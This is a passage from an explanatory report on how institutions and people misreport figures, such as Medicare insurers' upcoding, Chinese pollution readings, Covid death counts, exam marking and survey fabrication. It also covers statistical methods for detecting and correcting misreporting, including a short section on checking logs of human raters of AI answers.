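| Traditional Medicare | $10,000 | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Insurers' own reports | $8,000 | −$80,000 | $80,000 | 0 |

Fitting the payment model to the insurers' reports balances the government's budget at the honest insurer's expense, just as genuine homeowners lost part of their discount in the bank example. The honest insurer now loses $2,000 on every member with the condition, and it would keep losing money every year if it stayed honest. This gives it a reason to avoid such people or to start upcoding too. If it also reports 60 cases, the next fit lowers the payment to about $6,667 per code, and both insurers receive exactly what their patients cost.

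The revision Medicare introduced in 2024 changed which diagnoses count in its payment formula and how much each one counts, but Medicare still estimates the formula's coefficients from traditional Medicare records.

Incomplete records in traditional Medicare can produce overpayments even when every insurer is honest. Suppose 20 people in every 100 have the condition, but doctors in traditional Medicare record only 10 of them. The other 10 raise the average cost of people without the code, so the regression adds $1,111 to everyone's basic payment and only $8,889 for the code. A private insurer that truthfully reports all 20 cases then receives about $89,000 too much per 100 members. Some of the estimated $40 billion may therefore pay for true diagnoses. Fraud prosecutions could not recover that portion, but better records in traditional Medicare would reduce it.

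### The insurer's response to a coefficient

An insurer over-reports a diagnosis more when the formula pays more for it. Let θ be the payment per code, and let h set how fast the cost of finding and justifying false codes grows as the insurer adds more. The insurer then adds θ/h false codes per 100 members, by the same reasoning that gave the official's shading of w/k in the first section. Unlike in that section, whoever fits the formula sets the reward. Multiplying the number of false codes by the payment for each gives an overpayment of θ²/h per 100 members.

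With the payment per code θ at $10,000 and h at $2,000, the insurer adds 5 false codes and collects $50,000. Halving θ to $5,000 halves the false codes to 2.5 and cuts the overpayment to a quarter, $12,500. Small reductions in a coefficient can therefore save a lot of money, but they also underpay insurers for members who really have the condition.

Kaur and colleagues use a version of this model with many diagnoses, in which a matrix H replaces h and the insurer shifts its reports by H⁻¹θ. The matrix accounts for how faking one diagnosis may make another cheaper to fake, as when an insurer pays a contractor to search a patient's chart and the search turns up several codes at once. The model treats each diagnosis as a quantity that can rise by any fraction, which fits the share of an insurer's members with a code better than it fits one person's record.

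### The same deduction for every insurer

If all insurers have the same h, the government can keep the coefficients unchanged and deduct the known inflation, as investors did with the manager's report in the first section. Here the deduction is $50,000 per 100 members, or $500 per member. Kaur and colleagues prove that no other linear formula predicts costs better in this case.

The deduction is inaccurate when insurers are overpaid by different amounts. Suppose a second insurer of the same size has an h of $10,000, perhaps because it has no contractors to search charts. It adds one false code per 100 members and is overpaid by $100 per member, while the first is overpaid by $500. Deducting the average of $300 from both leaves the first insurer overpaid by $200 per member and the second underpaid by $200.

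Medicare's own deduction is a percentage, but it has the same flaw. A cut of 5.9 per cent almost exactly corrects an insurer whose scores are 6 per cent too high, the bottom of the range that Geruso and Layton found. An insurer at the top of the range, 16 per cent, still has scores about 9 per cent too high after the cut. The cut also underpays an insurer with accurate scores by 5.9 per cent.

Smaller coefficients help here because they narrow the gap between insurers' overpayments. Halving the payment for the condition to $5,000 leaves the two insurers overpaid by $125 and $25 per member. Deducting the average of $75 from both then leaves one overpaid by $50 and the other underpaid by $50. But smaller coefficients also underpay insurers whose members are sicker. If 12 per cent of one insurer's members truly have the condition and 8 per cent of another's do, halving the coefficient underpays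 the first by $100 per member and overpays the second by $100, even if Medicare raises the basic payment to keep the total right. Shrinking the coefficient is therefore worthwhile only if differences in insurers' coding are large enough relative to differences in their patients' health.

The trade-off can be written in one line. Let θ* be the accurate coefficient, v the variance of the true diagnosis across patients, and s² the variance of 1/h across insurers. If ease of upcoding is unrelated to patients' health, and the government deducts the average overpayment, the squared error that depends on the formula is

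(θ − θ*)²v + θ⁴s².

The first term is the loss from using the wrong coefficient, and the second comes from differences between insurers. When s² is zero, the best choice is θ*, however easy the diagnosis is to inflate. In this model, then, discounting a diagnosis is justified only when some insurers inflate it more than others.

Uncertainty about h is another reason to lower the coefficient, because the government may deduct the wrong amount. In an example from Kaur and colleagues, the accurate coefficient is 1 and 1/h may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Keeping the coefficient at 1 and deducting the middle value of 1.5 gives a worst-case squared error of 1. Halving the coefficient and deducting nothing reduces that error to 0.64. Combining the two corrections reduces it further, to about 0.31, because halving the coefficient narrows the overpayment to between 0.125 and 0.625 and the government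 can then deduct the midpoint.

### Dropping diagnoses and shrinking coefficients

In 2015 Geruso advised giving less weight to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate. Medicare went further with some of them in 2024, removing protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the formula because insurers coded them so intensively. It also gave diabetes with complications the same coefficient as diabetes without them. An insurer no longer gains by exaggerating the severity of a real case of diabetes, though it still gains by inventing one. Medicare now underpays for patients whose complications are real.

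Richard Kronick and colleagues have proposed removing the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to private insurers' heavier coding. Kaur and colleagues argue that choosing diagnoses this way takes account of at most one of the factors that matter. They study a regulator that cannot redesign its formula from scratch but can choose which diagnoses to include and how strongly to shrink the rest.

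The shrinking uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a larger λ makes the coefficients smaller. Because the same λ applies to every diagnosis, whether a highly manipulable one is worth keeping depends partly on the others. If a group of diagnoses predicts costs well and all of them are about equally easy to inflate, one λ can shrink the whole group by a suitable amount. If one diagnosis is far easier to inflate than the others, any λ large enough for it will shrink the others too much. The regulator may then do better to drop it, especially if a correlated diagnosis that is harder to fake carries much of the same information.

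Kaur and colleagues test their method on simulated patients, starting from 5,000 whose conditions come from a health survey, where people have little reason to exaggerate. Only 30 of the formula's 115 conditions occur in these data. The researchers generate costs from Medicare's published coefficients and use Kronick's figures to estimate how easily insurers can inflate each diagnosis. For each formula they test, they then simulate the upcoding it would induce, at the rate H⁻¹θ.

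A method that kept 25 of the 30 conditions and shrank their coefficients had about 40 per cent less squared error after upcoding than ridge regression on all 30. It also did better than dropping Kronick's ten groups. Six of those ten groups occur in the simulated data, and the method kept all six while dropping conditions not on Kronick's list. Keeping 20 conditions gave the lowest error, but it was only slightly lower than with 25.

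This is good evidence against ranking diagnoses by manipulability alone, but much weaker evidence that Medicare would save 40 per cent. The simulated insurers all respond equally, and exactly as the method assumes. The paper's proof implies that a regulator in that position could do better than every formula in the comparison by keeping the accurate coefficients and making one correct deduction. None of those formulas included a deduction, whereas Medicare already makes one. The argument for shrinking the coefficients depends on insurers differing or on costs not being known exactly, and the case study simulates neither condition.

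Factors other than prediction error also matter to patients. A formula with smaller coefficients pays too little for the sickest members, and insurers could respond by designing plans that discourage those members from enrolling. The simulation doesn't include this response.

Other proposals would change the data instead of the coefficients. Medicare could ignore diagnoses that appear only in an insurer's chart review, or add patients' own answers to health surveys. Patients gain nothing from an insurer's risk score, so their answers come close to an outside measurement. But insurers might try to influence those answers if payments depended on them.

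### A field test in Kenya

No formula that anticipates upcoding has been tested on real insurers. The closest test is an experiment on smartphone users in Nairobi, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Lenders in Kenya decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and some applicants learn what to change in their phone use. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid 1,557 people small rewards that depended on what an app inferred about them.

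The participants actually sent the texts and made the calls that the app counted, so the reports were true and, in the terms used here, the change in their phone use was genuine. But the income or intelligence that the app was meant to infer did not change. This affects the model in the same way as a false diagnosis, because a feature changes without any change in what it used to indicate.

The app recorded ordinary behaviour in some weeks and in others paid participants for one randomly chosen action, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else.

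The researchers then fitted two rules. For the standard rule, they used LASSO, a regression that shrinks coefficients and drops weak features, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. For the adjusted rule, they chose coefficients that would predict well after people had responded to them. To identify high earners, the standard rule deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The adjusted rule cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents, though it also deducted 0.121 cents for evening texts, and lowered the reward per call slightly, to 0.542 cents.

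The response formula explains why. The researchers estimate h at about 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made. The standard rule should therefore lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035) but make only about one more call (0.625/0.48).

In the last stage, participants learned that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The experiment randomized which rule they faced and whether they could see it. The table gives the typical error in the payment (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app tried to infer.

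| Conditions | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the adjusted version had an 11 per cent smaller error, a difference chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). When the rule was hidden, the two versions performed about equally, and people often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Medicare's formula is public and insurers employ experts to study it, so the visible-rule result in the bottom row is the relevant one.

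Björkegren and colleagues also found that showing people the standard rule made its errors 23 per cent larger than when it was hidden, while publishing the adjusted rule instead increased them by only 9.3 per cent. The result for income alone was not statistically significant, so the evidence comes from pooling many characteristics.

They compared their method with simpler remedies in simulations. Excluding the most manipulable behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, because some of those behaviours were informative, which agrees with Kaur and colleagues. Retraining the standard rule on each round of manipulated data brought its performance close to the adjusted rule's after about four rounds, but it then got worse again.

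Much of the method's advantage came from allowing for differences between people. The most capable tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least capable tenth. A version of the model that ignored unobserved differences predicted how well each published rule would perform no better than assuming that nobody responded. This is to be expected from the equation for insurers, because a response that is the same for everyone can be deducted.

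The experiment's conditions were very different from Medicare's. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, the rewards were a few dollars a week, and no rule used more than three features. An insurer with billions at stake would search harder for ways to respond. Medicare also seems unlikely to pay randomly chosen prices for diabetes codes to find out how insurers react. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Rules based on the guesses still clearly improved predictions for one characteristic in simulations, but made almost no difference for another.

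### Measuring how insurers respond

Medicare changes its prices whenever it revises the formula, and those changes could provide evidence in place of random payments. If the payment for a code rises and one insurer's use of it then rises more than another's, the first insurer probably finds that code easier to add. This comparison requires a measure of new coding that works even when the reference group's records are incomplete.

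Enache and Rose propose a measure of coding intensity that counts only diagnoses an insurer has not reported for a person before and accounts for when in the year they appear. For each programme, they plot the share of people who have received a new code by each date. The area under this curve is larger when more people get the code or get it sooner. Subtracting the area for traditional Medicare from the area for private plans gives the difference in coding intensity, and comparing this difference before and after a revision to the payment model shows whether it has changed. A similar comparison of the most severe and mildest forms of a condition can point to exaggerated severity.

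The adjustment for missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare uses conditions that ought to be recorded again every year. If only 90 per cent of the people with such a code last year have it this year, the adjustment treats 10 per cent as the rate of under-reporting and adds it to the traditional Medicare curve. That looks too crude for uncommon conditions. If doctors newly record a condition in 2 per cent of patients and miss a tenth of cases, the true figure is about 2.2 per cent, but adding 10 points gives 12 per cent.

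The estimators recovered the differences in upcoding that Enache and Rose had built into simulated data. They were also less affected by missing diagnoses than a measure similar to one that Medicare policymakers widely use. Enache and Rose could not run the same test on real insurers, because researchers have no individual records that show which codes are false. A rise in new codes after a price change could come from invented diagnoses or from a more thorough search for real ones, so Enache and Rose call what they detect "possible upcoding".

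## Can misreporting be seen in the pattern of the numbers?

Misreporting can leave traces in the reports themselves, which is useful when nobody has better records to compare them with. Seidman and Couzens found one in Washington, where reported counts of large and small thefts stopped rising and falling together. Such tests all assume something about how honest numbers behave. They flag honest reporters when that assumption is wrong, and they miss lies that leave the expected pattern intact.

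### First and last digits

In many large collections of figures, such as company accounts, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. According to Benford's law, the share that begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006) describes this as the pattern in numbers drawn evenly from a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance. A firm with sales of 1 million has to double them before the first digit changes, but a firm with sales of 9 million has to grow by only 11 per cent. At any moment, therefore, more firms will have sales that begin with a 1 than with a 9. People who make up figures rarely reproduce this pattern by accident.

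Honest data may not follow Benford's law if they cover only a small range, as the Election Integrity Partnership's *Vote Data Patterns used to Delegitimize the Election Results* (2020) points out. If every polling station has between 400 and 900 voters, for example, no total begins with a 1. Misreported figures can also follow the law. If every district overstated its output by 35 per cent, the first digits would look normal, because multiplying every figure by 1.35 moves them all the same distance along a logarithmic scale.

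Last-digit tests assume instead that each final digit should appear about 10 per cent of the time, because nothing that makes a town have 4,312 voters rather than 4,317 favours one ending over another. People who invent counts tend to use some digits too often, but counts that honest clerks round to the nearest 5 or 10 also fail the test. The test can't detect a reporter who adds the same number to every count, because this leaves the last digits as evenly spread as before. *What the Numbers Say* presents its digit test for election fraud as a complement to other methods, such as looking for unusual turnout.

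The case for using Benford's law to detect election fraud is weak. The political scientist Walter Mebane suggested in 2006 that the second digits of vote counts could become a standard test for fraud. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, examined elections that were either full of fraud or probably clean, and found that the law was about as good as a coin toss at telling them apart. In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane objected that the expected digits have to allow for ordinary features such as strategic behaviour, but accepted that whether the tests are useful for detecting fraud was still an open question. If the honest pattern differs from one election to the next, analysts need to know a great deal about an election before they can learn anything from its digits.

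### Bunching at a threshold

A threshold gives reporters a reason to change only the values close to it, which can leave a visible break in the distribution. Students' ability doesn't change suddenly at a pass mark, so the number of students at each score should change gradually. But in New York's high school exit exams, students were five times as likely to score 65, the main pass mark, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history (Andrews 2016).

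*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines New York's Regents exams, which were marked by teachers at the students' own schools. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out scores near the pass marks of 55 and 65, and used it to predict how many exams should have received those scores. There were fewer exams than predicted just below each pass mark, and a similar number of extra exams at or just above it. The researchers estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6 per cent of all the exams.

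A spike can have an innocent cause. On one exam in June 2004, twice as many students scored 77 as 76 or 78, because two different raw marks both converted to 77. Dee and colleagues corrected for this, but the best evidence of manipulation comes from two reforms. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking, and the manipulation disappeared.

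Teachers at every school shaded scores, though the share of borderline scores they raised varied from 24 per cent at the 10th percentile of schools to almost 60 per cent at the 90th. The statistical test could detect this because teachers shaded only near the pass marks. School ratings and teachers' bonuses did not explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues think that teachers largely wanted to help their students, so removing the bonuses would probably have changed little.

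The break shows roughly how many scores teachers raised, but not which ones, since many students with a 65 had earned it. It also shows only the extra manipulation near the threshold. If teachers had added two points to every exam, the whole curve would have shifted without a break, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not have told this apart from higher student ability.

Chinese cities faced a similar threshold. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if an air pollution index did not exceed 100, and officials' evaluations depended partly on the number of such days. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) explains why the distribution of honest readings should not drop suddenly at this limit, even if a city works hard to stay below it. Closing factories can move many days below the limit, but a city can't control pollution precisely enough to stop just short of it. A sudden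 drop exactly at the limit is therefore suspicious, even though bunching below it can come from real reductions in pollution.

They tested the underlying concentrations instead of the published index because the index formula can itself create a break. For PM10, 61 of 111 cities had a significant break, compared with about six expected by chance. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, so a general fault in how cities recorded pollution is unlikely to explain the PM10 breaks.

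Ghanem and Zhang note that a city could escape the test by subtracting the same amount from every day's reading, but they consider such methods unlikely. Later evidence suggests that cities did something similar. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days each year. If a city lowered one reading in ten by 20 micrograms, its average would fall by only 2 micrograms. Greenstone and colleagues found that average readings rose by about 28 micrograms when monitoring became automatic. The studies cover different cities and years, but changes near the threshold are probably too small to explain most of that rise.

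### Counts that vary too little

Invented counts can be too regular. If everyone in a country independently has the same small chance of dying of Covid on a given day, daily deaths follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. An average of 800 deaths a day then implies a standard deviation of about 28. Honest counts usually vary more, because infections come in clusters and offices register fewer deaths at weekends. The Poisson variance is therefore a minimum for honest counts.

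*Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) applied this test to Covid figures from 237 countries and territories. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 daily deaths. Their variance is 10.6, and only 7 of a million simulated Poisson weeks varied so little. Kobak flagged countries that had at least 15 such suspicious weeks, or four in a row, a rule that would produce almost no false alarms by chance. It flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. It also flagged 82 of Russia's 85 regions, but none of 60 US health jurisdictions.

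Laboratories working at full capacity could honestly report the same number of new cases every day, but that would not explain constant death counts. Officials might also have spread deaths evenly over a week without changing the total. Kobak still thinks deliberate tampering is the most likely explanation, and independent data support this. Of the ten countries where the rise in deaths from all causes most exceeded reported Covid deaths, the top eight had also failed the test.

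Kobak stresses that figures can pass the test without being accurate. Suppose daily deaths are Poisson with a mean of 800, and doctors attribute each death to some other cause with a probability of one half. The reported count is then Poisson with a mean and variance of 400, so it passes even though half the deaths are missing. The test can detect an official typing in plausible totals, but not doctors who each leave out some of the cases they see.

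### Answers that look alike

Teachers who alter answer sheets can leave a pattern across a whole class. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used suspicious answers together with unusual jumps in scores to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

Their method starts by predicting each pupil's answers from past scores and background. It then ranks classes on four signs of tampering:

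- an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- strong similarity on only a few questions
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

In 2002, Chicago's school system let the researchers help choose classes for a retest, which provided a check on this method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports on 117 classes, 76 of them suspected of cheating. The others were classes picked at random and classes with large gains but normal answer patterns, whose teachers were probably good rather than cheating. Three to four weeks after the original test, staff from the central office gave a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely.

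On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points in reading, more than the 15 or so that a typical pupil gains in a year. The classes with good teachers gained slightly, and the random group lost 2.3 points in reading and maths combined. More than 80 per cent of the most suspicious classes lost more in reading than any class with a good teacher. Any drop in effort because the retest didn't count would have lowered scores in the comparison classes too.

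The retest is strong evidence that most of the flagged classes had inflated scores, but much weaker evidence that the method finds most cheating. Four of the 76 classes were under suspicion only because of anonymous tips, and their scores fell by 6.8 points even though their answers would not have qualified them for a retest. The fourth sign, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, best predicted a fall in scores, but it would probably have missed the Italian teachers who filled in whole sheets correctly.

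Survey firms can fabricate interviews by copying real ones and changing a few answers. These copies can look normal on other tests because most of their answers come from real people. *Don't Get Duped* (Kuriakose and Robbins, 2015) searched over 1,000 public survey datasets for near duplicates, which it defined as respondents who matched another on more than 85 per cent of the questions. It considered a survey suspect if more than 5 per cent of its respondents were near duplicates. Nearly one in five surveys met that criterion.

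The 85 per cent limit comes partly from a simulation in which 1,000 people answered 100 yes/no questions, apparently with even odds on each. Each person's closest match gave the same answer on 66 per cent of the questions on average, and never on more than 85 per cent. But real questions often have a popular answer. If 90 per cent of people would say yes to a question, two honest respondents agree on it 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With 20 such questions, they have a better than one in four chance of matching on at least 18, so in a sample of 1,000 nearly everyone would have a near duplicate.

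Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, made this objection in detail in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*. They applied the limit to four US telephone polls with closely monitored interviewers, and 12 to 39 per cent of respondents exceeded it. In a survey on religion, 39 per cent of Mormons exceeded it but only 1 per cent of Jews did, because Mormons gave more similar answers. Deleting near duplicates would therefore have removed honest respondents from the groups that agree most. Pew had an interest in the dispute, since *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) lists Pew projects among the surveys under examination, but the arithmetic supports its objection.

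Near duplicates can still be a reason to investigate. Robbins defended the method in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) and described it as a way to detect potential fraud. In *How to get better survey data more efficiently*, Cohen and Warner (2021) compared 141 checks on 13,253 interviews from nine Latin American and Caribbean countries. The organisers had cancelled 7 per cent of the interviews. Similarity to another interview was the ninth most useful check for predicting a cancellation, and interview length was the third. Some of these checks had influenced the cancellations, so the ranking partly reflects the organisers' rules.

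### How many flagged reporters are guilty?

If fabrication is rare, even an accurate test will flag more honest reporters than fabricators. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reporters fabricate their data, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of honest reporters. It flags 18 fabricators and 49 of the 980 honest reporters, so only 27 per cent of those flagged are fabricators. If 200 of the 1,000 fabricated their data, the same test would flag 180 of them and 40 honest reporters, so 82 per cent of those flagged would be fabricators.

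Flagging only reporters who fail two tests reduces false alarms if the tests' errors are independent. With the same error rates, about 16 fabricators and two or three honest reporters would fail both. But the same innocent cause can make a reporter fail several tests. A careful survey firm that works in one religious community may produce both near duplicates and unusually low variation. A stricter limit also reduces false alarms, but it misses more fabricators. Chicago's retests concentrated on the top few per cent of suspicious classes, which helps to explain why so many of those classes' scores fell.

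This arithmetic assumes that fabricators' reports look different from everyone else's. If all 1,000 reporters shift their numbers by the same half point, deleting the 50 or so reporters that the test flags would leave the bias unchanged.

### Raters' logs

The logs of people who rate AI answers also contain times, choices and written comments. Reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. A rater who regularly finishes such a comparison in 20 seconds probably isn't reading both answers, although an expert may honestly reject an answer after one bad mistake.

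Patterns in the choices are harder to interpret. If the developer randomises which answer appears first, an honest rater should choose the first one about half the time. This check can catch a rater who always chooses the first answer, but not one who chooses by flipping a coin. Looking for raters with nearly identical choices runs into the same problem as with the Pew polls. According to Simmons and colleagues, two people with a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will match on at least 85 of them over 99 per cent of the time. Two careful raters could match as often when the comparisons are easy. Identical mistakes, or identical choices where other raters are evenly split, would be better evidence of copying.

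Bunching tests should work on completion times. If a platform pays only for tasks that last at least 60 seconds, a sharp peak at 61 seconds would suggest that some raters are waiting until they qualify for payment. The tests are less suited to ratings from 1 to 5. If a contractor earns a bonus for answers rated 4 or higher, a large number of 4s could mean that most answers are good. To find out, the developer would need to move the threshold, or remove it for a random batch of tasks, and see whether the 4s become less common.

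The closest large test comes from online surveys, where some respondents also rush through for a reward. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that checks for very fast responses or repeated identical answers miss most bogus respondents. Mercer tried other screens on 11,114 US respondents to a November 2024 survey. Before any screening, 7 per cent had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, some about uncommon characteristics. In earlier surveys of randomly sampled people, only 1 to 2 per cent answered similarly.

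A commercial service that checks for habitual yes answers, irrelevant or pasted text and suspicious devices reduced this share to 2 per cent, but it would have excluded nearly half the respondents. Asking about virtually impossible experiences, such as visiting the International Space Station, reduced the share about as much but flagged only 18 per cent of respondents, so the service would probably have excluded many honest people.

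Removing bogus respondents also made one estimate worse. The sample as a whole overstated support for the Democrats, but bogus respondents partly offset this error because they tended to say that they had voted for Donald Trump, who had won. Removing them therefore increased the overstatement. Careless raters' errors could similarly offset another bias in a reward model, so a developer should compare the model with trustworthy judgments both before and after removing suspicious raters.

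A review of survey fraud by NORC, a research organisation, warns that response times become less reliable when respondents use AI to answer. It also notes that genuine respondents who make little effort can trigger fraud checks, and that excluding them too strictly may bias the results.

### Reporters who know the test

A reporter who knows what honest data should look like can often fake it. An accountant can satisfy Benford's law by drawing a random number u between 2 and 6 and entering 10ᵘ as the amount. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (2021) generated fake accounting entries that passed three common versions of the Benford test. An official can add random variation to invented death counts. A teacher can change the answers to different questions for each pupil, which Jacob and Levitt recognise as the cleverer way to cheat.

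Investigators can respond with more detailed tests, such as those Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) designed in *Robust inference under Benford's law* for customs declarations by traders who deliberately imitate the law. These tests use the fractional part of the significand, which is the part after the decimal point when 4,730 is written as 4.730. This should help against traders who get only the first digits right, but numbers generated in full by the accountant's method would still match the law. The researchers say their tests can point to cases that need closer inspection but can't identify fabrication with certainty.

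Some reporters seem to consider the risk of detection. Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious pollution reports more often on days with good visibility, when residents would have less reason to doubt a low figure. Keeping checks secret can help catch such reporters. In the surveys that Cohen and Warner studied, interviewers knew that the organisers would record parts of their interviews and track their location, but did not know about most other checks. Some still cheated in ways the organisers were likely to catch, such as conducting interviews with no respondent present.

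Several checks together may deter a rater who wants to save time, because faking a convincing log could take as long as doing the work. An official who wants a higher growth figure has an easier option, because he needs no knowledge of statistics to add the same half point as everyone else.

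## Can one tell who misreports, and by how much, without seeing the truth?

If every reporter adds the same half point, an investigator can't detect it from the numbers alone and needs other information. Researchers have looked for it in the characteristics of the cases, in the later consequences of a true value, and in other raters' judgments of the same item.

### Comparing reporters on similar cases

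An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be inflating them, or it may have sick customers. Chang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by asking what different insurers would report about the same people. They describe each insurer's reluctance to misreport by a number λ.

In their example, which the first section introduced, an insurer's reward is its reported diagnosis rate r, and its cost of misreporting is λ(r − t)², where t is the true rate. It does best by reporting

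r = t + 1/(2λ).

This is the official's choice from the first section, with w equal to 1 and k equal to 2λ.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to misreport (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Overstatement | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10 per cent | 13.7 per cent |
| Lowest λ that fits the report | 5 | 3.7 |

An auditor who sees only the reported rates will suspect B, the more honest insurer. Knowing the reward and cost functions doesn't help much. A's report of 10 per cent is consistent with a true rate of 10 per cent and complete honesty, a true rate of zero and a λ of 5, or anything in between. The report therefore gives only a lower bound on λ, and ranking insurers by that bound would again make B look less honest.

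The auditor ranks the insurers correctly if it compares them on the same customers. If B insured A's customers, it would report 6.7 per cent where A reports 10 per cent. Because the true rate is the same in both cases, 5 per cent, the auditor can tell that A is less reluctant to misreport without knowing that rate. Chang and colleagues prove that this works for a broad class of reward and cost functions, as long as the insurers differ only in λ and in their customers.

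The comparison still can't show how much either insurer misreports. The 3.3-point gap would be the same if B were honest, or if both insurers overstated their rates by a further 10 points. But if neither insurer under-reports, A must overstate its rate by at least 3.3 points. If all insurers overstate their rates equally, the comparison shows no gap.

Since B does not insure A's customers, one can only estimate what it would have reported about them. Chang and colleagues train a model to predict a diagnosis from a person's characteristics and insurer, then change only the insurer. Medical researchers estimate the effect of a treatment in much the same way. The estimate is reliable only if the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference in health and both insurers have customers of each kind. The method also counts every remaining difference between the insurers as misreporting,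 so an insurer whose doctors find more real diabetes will look dishonest.

In simulations with 20 reporters, the approach worked well when the worst offenders served much healthier people, as in the example. With seven audits, the best version found 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average. A method that looks for unusual values found 52 per cent, and choosing at random would find 35 per cent. When the differences in health were largest, auditing the reporters with the highest rates was worse than choosing at random. When all reporters served similar people, the version that had done best no longer beat the search for unusual values, though another version still did. The data were simulated to satisfy the approach's assumptions, so these results are little guide to how it would perform when those assumptions fail.

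The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues had no claims data from private insurers, so they used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, where they thought providers might also gain from recording more diagnoses. They treated each US state as one reporter, ranked the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes in similar patients, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Four of the five statistics most positively correlated with suspected misreporting measured how common for-profit providers were.

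That fits the theory that profit encourages upcoding, but only one of the five correlations had a p-value below 0.05. Among 104 unrelated statistics, chance would typically produce two or three positive correlations that strong. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They recommend testing such rankings alongside existing audits, without acting on the rankings, before adopting them.

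### False reports have no consequences

Zapzalka and colleagues estimate how many of an insurer's diagnoses are false by looking at what happens to the patients. Metastatic cancer, for example, makes people more likely to die within the year. Patients falsely coded as having it don't have this added risk, so if an insurer's cancer codes predict death less strongly than the codes in trustworthy records, some of them may be false.

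Suppose trustworthy records show that 30 per cent of people with a condition die within a year, compared with 5 per cent of similar people without it, so the effect of the condition is 25 points. If a fifth of an insurer's codes for the condition are false, people with a code die at a rate of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 per cent, and the effect appears to be only 20 points. Dividing the missing 5 points by 25 gives the false share, one fifth. The bank could have used the same calculation on its homeowners. False claims had shrunk a difference of 6 points to 4.5, so the false share was 1.5/6, or a quarter.

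The calculation has to change slightly when a condition is more dangerous for some people than for others. Let m be the false share of an insurer's codes, and define three average effects on the risk of death:

- C is the clean effect for people with a code, meaning the effect that trustworthy records imply for people like them.
- R is the reported effect, which the insurer's own codes appear to have on the same people.
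- N is the clean effect for people without a code.

Each false code lowers the reported effect, because the effect the condition would have had on that person is missing. If the insurer picks people for false codes at random from those without the condition, the missing effect averages N. Therefore R = C − mN, and

m = (C − R)/N.

If C is 28 points, R is 25 and N is 20, then (28 − 25)/20, or 15 per cent, of the codes are false. Dividing by C instead of N would give 11 per cent.

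This method can detect shading even if every insurer does it equally, because it compares insurers with outside records rather than with each other. It can also separate misreporting from some kinds of genuine change. Zapzalka and colleagues simulated loan applicants whose claims to have a job were false a fifth of the time. The researchers' estimate stayed close to a fifth regardless of how many applicants had really found work. An estimate based on the increase in applicants claiming to have a job was wrong whenever some of them had really found one.

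They then studied 166,539 people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. To compare similar people, they used diagnoses from the year before the switch, which the private insurers had not supplied. They estimated the clean effects from a sample of 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Insurers have no reason to invent diagnoses that bring them no payment, so the estimated false share for those diagnoses should be zero.

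| Diagnosis | Brings payment | Estimated false share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1 per cent | −10.1 to 6.4 |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8 per cent | −7.4 to 1.2 |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8 per cent | 3.2 to 24.8 |
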